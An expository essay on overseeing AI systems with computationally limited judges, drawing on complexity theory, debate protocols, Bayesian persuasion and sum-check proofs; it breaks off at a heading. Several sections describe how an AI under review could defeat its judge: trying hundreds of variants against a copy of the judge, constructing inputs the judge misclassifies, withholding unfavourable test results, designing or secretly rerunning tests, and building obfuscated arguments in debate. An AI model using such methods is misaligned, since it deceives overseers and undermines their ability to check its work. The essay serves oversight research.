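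The quantum algorithm among the lattice results Anthropic shared in November does not threaten the assumption that BPP ≠ SZK, because BPP concerns ordinary computers. The results are relevant because some cryptosystems depend on problems in SZK being hard, and lattice problems are the basis of several encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes the algorithm, which takes only slightly more than polynomial time on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without that structure.

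On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect the new US standards. The companies did not say which cryptography is affected, and they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

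If the weak systems prove to be based on problems in SZK, there will be less support for the assumption. But it is false only if ordinary computers can solve every SZK problem quickly, and neither announcement describes an algorithm that does this. The example of a judge who cannot read encrypted evidence is similarly robust, since it requires only one secure public-key system.

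## When the evidence is chosen by an interested party

The usual objection to worst-case theorems is that the hard cases may never come up. Heuristics often do surprisingly well on practical instances of NP-hard problems, and *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) considers theoretical models that might explain why. A judge who misreads one file in a billion is good enough for most purposes, unless someone deliberately looks for that file.

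### Typical cases and chosen cases

A worst-case guarantee covers every input, while an average-case guarantee covers inputs from one particular source and tolerates failures if they are rare enough. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) point out in *Average-Case Complexity* that it would be absurd to call an algorithm efficient if it is fast on 70% of inputs and exponentially slow on the rest. Leonid Levin's 1986 definition lets some inputs take longer, provided the slower ones are correspondingly rarer.

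The theory mostly deals with samplable sources, which are those a polynomial-time program can generate, because anything that occurs in nature is plausibly samplable. Bogdanov and Trevisan list as a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average for such a source. If it doesn't, we may live in what Russell Impagliazzo called Heuristica, where some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but for every samplable source there is a fast algorithm that rarely fails on it. An overseer there could build one good judge for a certain team's code and another for drug trials.

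No single fast judge could be good on all sources, though. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) prove in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* that if P ≠ NP, every fast deterministic algorithm for an NP-complete problem errs often on inputs from some samplable source. A judge's good record on cases from one source therefore does not guarantee good performance on another, and an AI with some control over what reaches the judge can change the source.

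An AI may be able to exploit a judge's errors by trial and error. Suppose a judge approves 1% of unsafe programs, and an AI has a copy of the judge. The AI writes 500 unsafe variants of a program, tries them on the copy and submits one that passes. If the judge's errors on the variants are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. The AI doesn't need to know beforehand where the judge fails, but it needs more attempts if the judge errs less often. An error rate of one in a million would require about a million attempts, and a rate of one in $10^{18}$ would require too many for trial and error to be feasible.

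### Using the judge to find its own mistakes

The proof by Gutfreund and his co-authors works no matter how rare the mistakes are. It is simplest for a cautious judge that must decide whether any input can trigger a fault in a program, which is a SAT question. This judge says "yes" only after finding a triggering input and checking it, so it can err only by clearing a faulty program.

An AI with the judge's code considers the statement "the judge clears some program of length $n$ that has a triggering input". If the judge makes any mistake at length $n$, the statement is true. It is an NP statement, because a program and its triggering input form a certificate that anyone can check by running the judge. The AI can therefore translate the statement into a new SAT question and give it to its copy of the judge.

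- If the judge answers "no", it is wrong about this new question.
- If the judge answers "yes", it has to produce a certificate, which is a program that the judge wrongly clears, along with the input that triggers the fault.

If the judge answers without producing certificates, a similar argument gives a set of at most three formulas, and the judge gets at least one of them wrong. The AI needs the judge's code and somewhat more computing time than the judge uses, but it doesn't need to be able to solve hard problems itself.

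If the judge answers "no", the AI knows that a certificate exists but doesn't have one. *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) gives a method that finds misjudged formulas together with settings that satisfy them. It works for infinitely many formula lengths, provided that NP contains problems with no fast randomised algorithm whose "yes" answers are always right. An AI could then submit a program that the judge clears, while knowing the input that triggers the fault.

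Judges who use fresh random numbers are also vulnerable. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raises the error rate that a suitable source can force on a randomised judge from just under 1/6 to just under 1/3, assuming that some NP problems are outside BPP. Keeping the judge's code secret does not guarantee protection either. Bogdanov and colleagues also construct a source of formulas and solutions that is hard for every algorithm that runs within a fixed polynomial time limit, so a sender with more time than the judge does not need the code.

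The attack extends to judges who report posteriors. The variable-by-variable procedure used to prove Dagum and Luby's theorem turns any such judge into a SAT solver that checks its final answer. If the solver misses the solution to a formula with $n$ variables, the AI has a list of the $n$ Bayesian networks on which the solver queried the judge, and the judge's posterior was wrong by at least 1/2 on at least one of them.

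These constructions are far from practical. The new SAT question encodes the judge's whole computation, so for a judge who performs $10^{15}$ operations it has roughly that many clauses or more, and an overseer would notice a file that large. The theorem rules out a fast judge who is reliable on every source, but it does not show how to construct short, natural-looking files that fool a fast judge.

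### Five passes out of twenty

An interested party can often mislead a judge by leaving out evidence, which takes no difficult computation. Suppose a good system passes 90% of tests and a bad one passes 50%, the tests are independent, and the two kinds of system are equally common. A developer shows the judge five passes. If the developer ran only these five tests, a good system had a $0.9^5 = 0.59$ chance of passing them all and a bad one had a $0.5^5 = 0.03$ chance, so the probability that the system is good is 95%.

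Now suppose the developer ran $m$ tests and shows five passes whenever there are at least five to show. The judge should compare the probabilities of getting at least five passes in $m$ tests. Calling these $G_m$ for a good system and $B_m$ for a bad one, we have

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{five passes shown}) = \frac{G_m}{G_m + B_m}.$$

| Tests the developer ran | $G_m$ | $B_m$ | Probability that the system is good |
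|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 73% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 62% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 50% |

If the developer runs twenty tests, nearly every bad system will pass at least five, so showing five passes is almost no evidence that the system is good. A judge who thinks the developer was equally likely to have run five tests or twenty should arrive at a probability of about 61%.

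The developer's habits matter as much as the number of tests. If the judge knows that the developer ran twenty tests and always shows every pass, then five passes mean fifteen failures, and the system is almost certainly bad. The same five true results can thus support a 95%, 50% or almost zero probability that the system is good. To update correctly, the judge needs a model of what the developer knew, what it could have shown, and how it chose what to show.

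Here the model needs only a binomial formula, because the tests are independent and only the number of passes matters. In general, the judge has to sum over everything the speaker may have withheld, which is the same kind of sum that makes exact inference hard.

### Feature debates

A second speaker with the opposite interest could show the judge the failures. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey analyse this arrangement in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with a model they call feature debate. A world $w$ is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is about a quantity $f(w)$, also between 0 and 1, such as how safe a program is. The judge knows the prior over worlds but not which world is actual, while both debaters know everything.

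The debaters simultaneously give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed $N$. They cannot lie about a feature, since the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge computes the posterior mean $\hat f$ of the quantity from the revealed features. The first debater receives

$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

and the second receives the negative of this, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

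These payoffs reward debaters for predicting the judge. With optimal play, one debater pushes $\hat f$ up and the other pushes it down. The final value of $\hat f$ is one of two values, depending on who speaks last. The best answers are exactly those between the two values. If the values coincide, both debaters give the same answer, and that answer may be false.

The debate produces the correct answer if that answer depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as 1 in the worst world, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

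Suppose a program has ten modules, each safe with probability 1/2, and is safe only if all of them are. All ten are in fact safe, and each debater has five turns. The honest debater reveals five safe modules, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then assigns a probability of $1/2^5$, or about 3%, to the program being safe. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

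The paper acknowledges that the judge in this model ignores how the debaters select evidence. The opponent knew the whole program and had five chances to name an unsafe module, but did not. A judge who took that into account would conclude that there isn't one. Some of the failure therefore comes from the judge's naivety about the debaters, so longer debates are not the only remedy.

Parity questions are harder to repair in this way, because a partial list of features favours neither side. If the answer depends on whether the number of faulty modules is odd or even, and each module is faulty with probability 1/2, the judge stays at 50% until the last module is known. If faults are rare, the judge can alternate between being confidently wrong and confidently right. Suppose each of ten modules has a 1% chance of being faulty, and all ten are faulty. The judge's probability of "odd" is 92% after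 learning of one faulty module and 7% after learning of two.

A dishonest debater can also stall. Suppose a program may contain an unlikely problem, such as a dangerous function call, and an equally unlikely fix elsewhere that makes it harmless. If the dishonest debater reveals the call, the program looks unsafe, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix has five parts, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one of the dishonest debater's.

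Kovařík and Carey suggest running a debate in both orders and distrusting it if the result changes a lot. This test detects debates that depend on who has the last word, but a stable result can still be wrong, as in the ten-module example, where the judge ends at 3% in either order.

### Independent evidence and bounded stakes

The model gives clearer guarantees when the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer. Each piece then adds separately to the log-odds, each debater reveals the strongest items on its own side, and the order in which they speak doesn't matter. The judge's error comes from the items that neither debater had time to reveal.

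In the example of the twenty tests, each pass multiplies the odds of "good" by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and each failure multiplies them by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. A developer reveals passes until it runs out of them, and a critic does the same with failures. Each then shows irrelevant facts. The judge treats whatever they show as a random sample.

| What the judge sees | Bad system, 10 of 20 tests passed | Good system, 18 of 20 tests passed |
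|---|---|---|
| Five passes from the developer alone | 95% | 95% |
| Debate with five turns each | 0.6% | 43% |
| Debate with ten turns each | 0.004% | 93% |
| All twenty results | 0.004% | 99.9% |

Adding the critic exposes the bad system at once. But the short debate is unfair to the good system, because the two failures the critic reveals slightly outweigh the five passes the developer has time to reveal. A judge who knew there were twenty tests, and that the critic could find only two failures, could infer that the system passed the other eighteen.

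Since strong evidence comes out early, the judge can stop once the losing side can't catch up. If a debater's latest item multiplied the odds by 1.8, each later item from that debater will multiply them by at most 1.8.

Kovařík and Carey also consider questions where some features matter much more than others. In their example, the $i$-th feature can change the answer by at most $1/2^i$, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. Either debater can work through the important digits alone, and after $1+2+\dots+n$ rounds the error is at most

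$$\frac{n+2}{2^{n+1}}.$$

For $n = 13$, which takes 91 rounds, this is below 0.1%, even though the answer may depend on infinitely many features. An overseer who can set similar limits on how much each undisclosed fact could matter can estimate how long a debate needs to be.

### When rivalry protects a naive judge

Economists studied similar questions about lobbyists, litigants and regulators long before AI debate was proposed. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) ask when competition between parties who supply verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They find that this depends on how much the judge knows and how sceptical the judge is.

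If the judge is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, one interested party may be enough to inform the judge. Suppose the judge knows that the developer ran twenty tests and counts every missing result as a failure. A developer with eighteen passes will show all eighteen, because hiding any would hurt its case. A developer with ten passes can do no better than show all ten, which still leaves the judge's probability at 0.004%.

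If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between the parties isn't generally enough to bring out the truth. It can be enough when their interests are sufficiently opposed, because whichever party gains from the truth will present the evidence for it. Feature debates with enough turns work for the same reason. In other settings, Milgrom and Roberts find that the judge needs both competition and scepticism.

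*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that when any sender can reveal the full truth and one sender's gain is another's loss, each sender's equilibrium payoff is the same as if everything had been revealed. Further conditions are needed to ensure that the senders do reveal everything.

Verifiability also matters. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) models two equally informed senders with conflicting interests who can misreport but lose something by doing so. If the loss is large enough to deter misreporting, the judge can rely on their reports and always choose correctly. If it is smaller, the judge may hear two conflicting reports and choose wrongly. For an overseer, this is an argument for making small factual claims easy to check before adding more debaters.

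Rivalry may also produce less information when attention takes effort. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) models two senders competing for a receiver whose payoff is reduced by the effort of processing what they offer, in proportion to a number $k$. If $k$ is above 0 but no greater than 1/2, no equilibrium has both senders offering full information. Above 1/2, such an equilibrium exists for some priors, and the range of those priors widens as $k$ grows. Part of the reason is that a receiver for whom attention takes effort wouldn't use all the information even if both senders offered it.

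### Designing the test itself

In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender designs the process that generates the evidence, whereas the parties discussed so far chose which existing evidence to show. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a sender who commits to a signalling scheme, which gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. The receiver knows the scheme, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action best for itself.

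Suppose 20% of systems are good, and a judge approves any system that is at least 50% likely to be good. With no further evidence, the judge rejects everything. A developer who wants approvals designs a test that every good system passes, along with a quarter of the bad ones. Out of 100 systems, 20 good ones and 20 bad ones pass. A system that passes is therefore exactly 50% likely to be good, so the judge approves all 40, half of which are bad.

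Even an ideal Bayesian judge is at a disadvantage if the party under review designs the test. The judge knows the test's error rates and makes no arithmetic mistakes, so more computing power wouldn't change the verdict. But an overseer who chose the test could pick one that fewer bad systems pass.

A judge with limited computation may not know what a pass means. If the developer supplies the test as a program, Liu's theorems imply that no fast judge can always work out the best response, even when the only signals are "pass" and "fail". A developer never needs more than these two signals to persuade an ideal judge who chooses between two verdicts. But with so few signals, a judge with limited computation can still do well on average by simulating the test and tallying the results.

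Developers can also rerun a test in secret until it passes. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who may run several experiments and show only the most favourable result. A rational receiver discounts favourable results for this, so they have to be stronger evidence to persuade. In the example, suppose the judge knows that the developer can make five attempts and will show a pass if there is one. A pass then persuades the judge only if a bad system passes a single attempt at most 5.6% of the time, instead of 25% when there is only one attempt. At that 5.6% rate, a judge who wrongly believed there had been only one attempt would put the probability of "good" at 82%, when it is really 50%.

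If the judge is rational, a sender who makes secret attempts can't do better than it could by committing to one test. If the judge can also punish the sender, for example by rejecting everything, then in some equilibrium the sender does just as well as it would with commitment. The extra attempts are harmful when the judge doesn't suspect them.

Work on imperfect receivers usually models their limits as a penalty or a bias. *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) adds a penalty term to the receiver's objective to represent bounded rationality. It also notes that the sender's problem, finding the most persuasive scheme, is NP-hard in general. A developer facing a complicated judge may therefore have to settle for a good scheme instead of the best one.

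A sender may also have to learn how a judge behaves. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), a receiver who chooses between two actions has an outside source of information that the sender can neither see nor control. The sender doesn't know how informative that source is and sees only the receiver's action after each round. An AI that repeatedly submits work to the same overseer is in a similar position. Even if the overseer keeps some evidence from the AI, the AI can still learn from approvals and rejections as long as the overseer's private source stays the same.

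The judge can also move first. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) lets the receiver commit in advance to a policy for choosing actions, and each policy creates a different game among the senders. In oversight, one such policy is the rule that missing results count as failures. This rule works only if the overseer knows which tests the developer ran, so the overseer should fix the list of tests before the developer sees any results.

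## Checking a conclusion the judge cannot compute

The parties who want a particular verdict often have far more computing power than the judge, and the judge can require them to use it. Computing a posterior may be infeasible for the judge, but checking one that someone else has computed can be much easier, just as it is easier to check that a setting of the variables satisfies a logical formula than to find one that does.

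Proving how many settings satisfy a formula is harder than proving that at least one does. For a formula with 300 variables, a list of the satisfying settings might be too long for anyone to read, and the judge would still have to check that none was missing. No known method of writing a short proof works for every formula. But a prover can convince the judge of the count in a short conversation, provided the prover can't predict the judge's questions.

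### The sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, a fast judge with a source of random numbers questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover convinces the judge of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover can convince the judge of a false claim with probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange makes both kinds of error as rare as desired.

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced a protocol for checking the permanent, which counts the ways of giving every worker a job. The protocol overturned theorists' belief that interactive proofs could do little more than ordinary certificates. Other researchers soon adapted the technique to logical formulas to produce the sum-check protocol.

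The protocol needs a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Georgetown's *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides, gives the recipe: replace "$x$ or $y$" by $x + y - xy$, and "and" by multiplication. The fault formula, "($a$ or $b$) and ($b$ or $c$)", becomes

$$g(a,b,c) = (a + b - ab)(b + c - bc).$$

Adding up $g$ over the eight settings gives 5. But $g$ is also defined at points that are not settings, such as $a = 7$, and the judge uses these points in its questions.

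1. The prover claims that the total is 5 and sends the polynomial $2 + a$, which should be the sum of $g$ over all values of $b$ and $c$ with $a$ left open. The judge checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, which they do, since $2 + 3 = 5$. The judge then picks a random number for $a$, say 7, where the polynomial equals 9.
2. The prover now has to show that $g$ with $a = 7$ adds up to 9 over the values of $b$ and $c$. It sends $7 + b - 6b^2$. The values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 2, which add up to 9. The judge picks $b = 3$, where the polynomial equals $-44$.
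3. The prover sends $22c - 33$. The values at 0 and 1 are $-33$ and $-11$, which add up to $-44$. The judge picks $c = 10$, where the polynomial equals 187.
4. The judge computes $g(7, 3, 10) = (-11)(-17) = 187$ directly and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims six solutions instead. The true polynomial, $2 + a$, would fail the first check, so the prover has to send another, such as $2 + 2a$, which agrees with the true one only at $a = 0$. At $a = 7$ the false polynomial gives 16 where the true value is 9, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a random choice of point almost always leaves the prover with a false claim. In the last round, the judge calculates $g$ and finds the error.

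In practice the judge works with remainders modulo a prime $p$, which keeps the numbers short. If there are $n$ variables and no variable has degree above $d$, a false claim survives with probability at most

$$\frac{nd}{p}.$$

MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) derive this bound, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof of it. The prime should be larger than $2^n$, because otherwise two different counts could leave the same remainder. For a formula with 300 variables, each in at most 20 clauses, the prover sends 300 polynomials with 21 coefficients each, and a false count passes the check with probability below $10^{-86}$.

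Verifying a posterior takes two such checks. To confirm that $b$ has probability 4/5, the judge verifies that the fault formula has five satisfying settings and that "the fault formula and $b$" has four. In the second check, the prover's first message is the constant 2, because for each value of $a$, two satisfying settings have $b$ true.

The method also works when the probabilities are uneven, because a Bayesian network is already a product of tables and each table can be written as a polynomial. In the code example, the request was vague with probability 0.3, so that table becomes $0.3v + 0.7(1-v)$. To show that "unsafe, with both alarms" has probability 0.032, the prover would start with

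$$0.64\,(0.7 - 0.4v)(0.02 + 0.1v),$$

whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0.032. (Multiplying everything by a power of ten gives whole numbers.) A second check of the total for safe code then gives the posterior of 63%. The judge's work depends on the length of the tables, and treewidth makes no difference to it.

Treewidth does affect the prover's running time. An honest prover's time grows as $2^n$ in general, but if the treewidth is small enough, it can find each polynomial by variable elimination. For the earlier network of 50 variables with treewidth 40, one elimination takes about a day at a billion steps a second. The prover would need a few hundred eliminations for each sum, which is feasible with enough computers. The judge would need well under a second.

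If a circuit computes the answer, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum takes less computation. According to the MIT notes, the prover's time is polynomial in the circuit's size, while the judge's time grows with the input's length and the circuit's depth, but only slightly with the circuit's size.

### Debate without polynomials

Adi Shamir extended the sum-check technique to every problem in PSPACE, so a single prover is in theory as powerful as the two debaters in Irving, Christiano and Amodei's theorem. Two debaters are still useful because sum-check requires a formula the judge can evaluate at points like $a = 7$. A human reviewer may be able to tell whether a program is safe with a certain library or without it, but it is meaningless to ask whether the program is safe with seven times the library.

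Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about single provers are false when part of the computation is a black box that returns answers but has no known code, such as human judgment. Lund and colleagues had already noted that their own result fails for some black boxes. Protocols with two competing provers can work without the polynomials.

Suppose Alice claims that the fault formula has six satisfying settings, and Bob disagrees. The judge asks Alice how many have $a$ true and how many have $a$ false. Alice says three and three. Only two satisfying settings have $a$ false, so Bob disputes the second three. Alice splits those three settings into two with $b$ true and one with $b$ false, and Bob disputes the last one. Alice says that this setting has $c$ true. The judge checks the setting where $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, sees that "$a$ or $b$" fails, and decides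 for Bob.

The judge had to do a few additions and check one setting. With 300 variables, the debate would take 300 such steps. Irving and colleagues use the same halving procedure to count prime numbers, where the judge's final task is to test whether one number is prime.

Their general proof treats the debate as the standard hard game for PSPACE, in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula. Alice claims that the first player can win, so she plays first and Bob plays second. The judge evaluates the formula at the end. If Alice is right, she can win whatever Bob does, and otherwise Bob can always stop her. Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into such a game, so perfect play gives the right answer to all of them.

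The number of statements determines which problems a debate can decide. With no statements, the judge can decide only the problems in P. With one, Alice can supply a certificate, which extends the range to NP. Each further statement appears to add harder problems, and debates whose length can grow polynomially with the length of the question cover PSPACE.

In the counting debate, Alice is bound by the numbers she has already given. Irving and colleagues tested how much such commitments help, using images of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which was a classifier trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen in a debate, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its digit in advance, and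 74.4% of the time if it did not.

### Limiting the honest debater's work

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Bob needs it in the counting debate. To find the false half of a claim about 300 variables, he may have to count the satisfying settings among $2^{299}$ possibilities. An honest debater with realistic computing power could lose just because the calculation takes too long.

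Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which the judge checks only a fixed number of steps, limits this burden. The honest debater should need little more time than carrying out the computation once, even against an opponent with unlimited time. In the table below, $T$ is the number of steps in the computation, $S$ is the memory it uses, $\ell$ is the length of one question to a human, and $K$ measures how sensitive the result is to the human answers. The entries omit constant factors.

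| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers | $T \log T$ | $S \log T$ | 1 |
| Fixed human answers, cross-examination | $T \log T$ | $\ell \log T$ | 1 |
| Variable human answers, cross-examination | $K^2\, T \log T$ | $K^2 + \ell \log T$ | $K^2$ |

In the protocol without cross-examination, Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the computation, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. With cross-examination, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge checks it. The judge and the debaters may also question separate copies of each debater, which cannot coordinate their answers.

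Human answers and sampling algorithms both involve chance, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Irving and colleagues warned that Alice could choose the "random" events in a simulation so that each looks plausible but together they lead to a very unlikely outcome. In the newer protocol, Alice states the probability of each event, and each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of their sum decides whether the event happens. If either debater does choose at random, the other cannot bias the result.

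The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that 3/4 of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw, and nobody has to check the rest of the review. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

Small errors in such probabilities may add up, so the bounds depend on $K$. If the probabilities of the human answers change by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability that the whole computation outputs "yes" changes by less than $K\varepsilon$. The protocol saves human effort only when $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$. Even a constant number of questions can be large. With the constants in the published protocol and $K = 1$, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. A tighter analysis could probably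 reduce that number greatly.

Bayesian judgment can be very sensitive to small errors. If a reviewer overstates the likelihood ratio of each of a hundred independent clues by 5%, the final odds are about 131 times too high.

The protocol also doesn't shorten the computation itself. If the only way to find a posterior is to list $2^{300}$ cases, then $T$ is at least that large and no honest debater can finish. The bounds are useful for posteriors that a human can't compute but a powerful AI can, for example by running the bounded-variance sampling algorithm for a long time. They also cover problems in NP if the honest debater already has the certificate, since the time to find it doesn't count.

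### How much of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, a paper from February 2026, measures the judge's effort by debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the smallest number of bits the judge has to read, from the input and the debaters' statements together, to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well. The debaters have unlimited computing power and may write as much as they like.

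If a circuit of $s$ two-input gates computes the function, then

$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits for a circuit of $s$ gates. The judge reads Bob's choice and three more bits, the gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave for it, and checks that output against the gate's truth table. If Bob can't find a faulty gate, Alice's final output stands. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits.

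The same procedure applies to the judge's own work in any other debate. If a judge would need a circuit of $n^3$ gates to evaluate a debate about an $n$-bit input, Alice can write out that evaluation, and a new judge reads only $3\log_2 n + 3$ bits. The paper proves that debates in which the judge reads $O(\log n)$ bits decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra help that depends only on the length of the input.

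The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads $q$ bits, choosing each location based on the bits already read, could read fewer than $2^q$ different locations across all possible inputs. So if the answer can depend on any of the $n$ input bits, $q$ must be at least about $\log_2 n$. A randomised judge who errs up to a third of the time can save at most about three bits.

For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a total of around 20 queries however complex the problem, but that is the lower bound. The guaranteed total is 43 if the original judge needs a circuit of $n^2$ gates, and 63 if it needs $n^3$. Both are tiny compared with a million, but the measure counts all bits equally. Looking up a gate's output takes no judgment, whereas an expert may need a week to determine one bit that records whether a study has a serious flaw.

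### What the protocols take for granted

A sum-check or a debate can show that a posterior follows from a model, but the posterior is useful only if the model is right. The figure of 4/5 for fault $b$ assumes that each fault is present half the time. If each is present 10% of the time, the correct posterior is 92%, and a valid proof of 4/5 would mislead the judge. The parties have to agree on the prior and the likelihoods beforehand, or settle them some other way.

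They could debate the model too. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece of evidence, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the stated confidence is too high. One debater could also summarise all the evidence, and the other could challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues expect this to work when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, and are unsure about other cases. Independent clues combine by addition on the log-odds scale, but the two alarms in the code example don't, because an unfamiliar library can cause both.

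The prover also has to calculate the posterior. Doing this exactly is #P-hard, so for some networks no feasible prover could do what the honest prover is supposed to do. This failure is safe in sum-check, because the judge rejects any claim the prover cannot support, but it can be dangerous in a debate, where a false argument may win if the honest debater can't find the mistake. Prover-estimator debate tries to solve this problem.

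Finally, the judge needs to answer the last small question correctly, and in a debate the dishonest side can influence which question that is. When Alice claimed six settings, she also chose where to put the extra one. If she had known of a setting the judge would wrongly accept, she could have put the extra one there and won. One such error among $2^{300}$ settings is enough if Alice can find it. A sum-check prover can't choose the final point, because the judge picks it at random. If the judge miscalculated at one point in a thousand, a false claim's chance of success would rise by at most one in a thousand.

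Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate a judge who is wrong on some limited set of questions. Experiments would have to measure how often real judges err. The debaters also have to predict human answers accurately, because humans answer questions only during training. When the system is in use, the overseer accepts Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### Questions without a formal specification

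Many important questions in oversight have no agreed model. For example, whether deploying the next AI system would do more good than harm depends on how the whole world responds, including existing AI systems. One commenter on a proposal by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers this question the crux of the case for debate. Answering it seems to require simulating a system too complex for any shortcut, and the commenter doubts that a debate could come close to proving an answer, even if nobody lied.

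The proposal contains a partial answer in its sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The safety case does not need a formal model of the world. It specifies a procedure that expands every argument and counterargument, has a simulated human judge assess each line of reasoning, and combines the results. The procedure would take far too much computation to run, and a debate is meant to give the same answer by following a single line of reasoning. Similarly, the caffeine review uses a research plan in ordinary language as its program. A forecast could also follow such a plan, with rules for choosing comparable past cases and adjusting for differences.

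This answers the objection that debate has nothing to verify, but the overseer learns only what the procedure would conclude. UK AISI lists several reasons why that conclusion could be false. Some truths may be accessible only through intuitions built from many examples, which no chain of explicit arguments can reproduce. A debater could change a word's definition between parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would miss the change. Biases that people share also won't average out during training the way random human errors should.

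In the discussion that followed, Geoffrey Irving suggested formalising part of a subject, checking the formal version against human judgment where people are reliable, and relying on it for harder questions. Wei Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that such a formalisation is right, citing decision theory, where promising proposals had turned out to be flawed. Irving answered that a flawed theory can still be useful within known limits, as Newtonian physics is. Debaters could argue that a question lies beyond those limits, and the overseer would decline to use the AI's answer if so persuaded. Dai doubted that anyone could define the limits precisely enough, especially with adversaries looking for gaps.

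In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance instead of answering and shows that the ignorance is justified. If Alice supports a forecast with a plausible story about the future, Bob might offer an equally plausible one that ends differently, as evidence that such stories can't settle the question. But a dishonest debater could do the same to a sound forecast, and the judge would have to decide which story was more probable. Sum-check and halving can't make that comparison for the judge without an agreed model.

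## Obfuscated arguments and debate between computationally limited AIs

In the debate about how many settings satisfy a formula, Bob may need unlimited computing power to find the false half of Alice's count. An obfuscated argument relies on this kind of difficulty. Its conclusion is false, but neither debater can feasibly find the faulty step. A liar can therefore beat an equally capable opponent who knows the conclusion is false.

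### Debates about physics problems

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this happens in debates between people. Their debaters argued over physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. To make sure the problems would be hard for the judges, they required them to get five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. In each round, the debaters made claims and objected to each other's, then continued with one disputed claim.

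Several dishonest tricks had remedies. For example, cross-examination forced debaters to commit to one meaning of an ambiguous word, so they couldn't choose a convenient one later. But there was no remedy for obfuscated arguments, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied.

In the logical version of their recipe, Alice defends a false statement $S$ by picking a statement $D$ that neither side can settle. She asserts "$D$ implies $S$" and "if $D$ implies $S$, then $S$", which together prove $S$. Since $S$ is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, the first if $D$ is true and the second if $D$ is false. Alice then defends both assertions in the same way, which gives four statements, then eight, always with exactly one false. After seven rounds there are 128 statements, and each is true with probability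 99.2%.

A more familiar example uses a large number that is hard to factor, but that a fast test can show is not prime without finding a factor. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains one. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to say which range contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater could expose this trick by explaining that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

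### A hundred steps and one mistake

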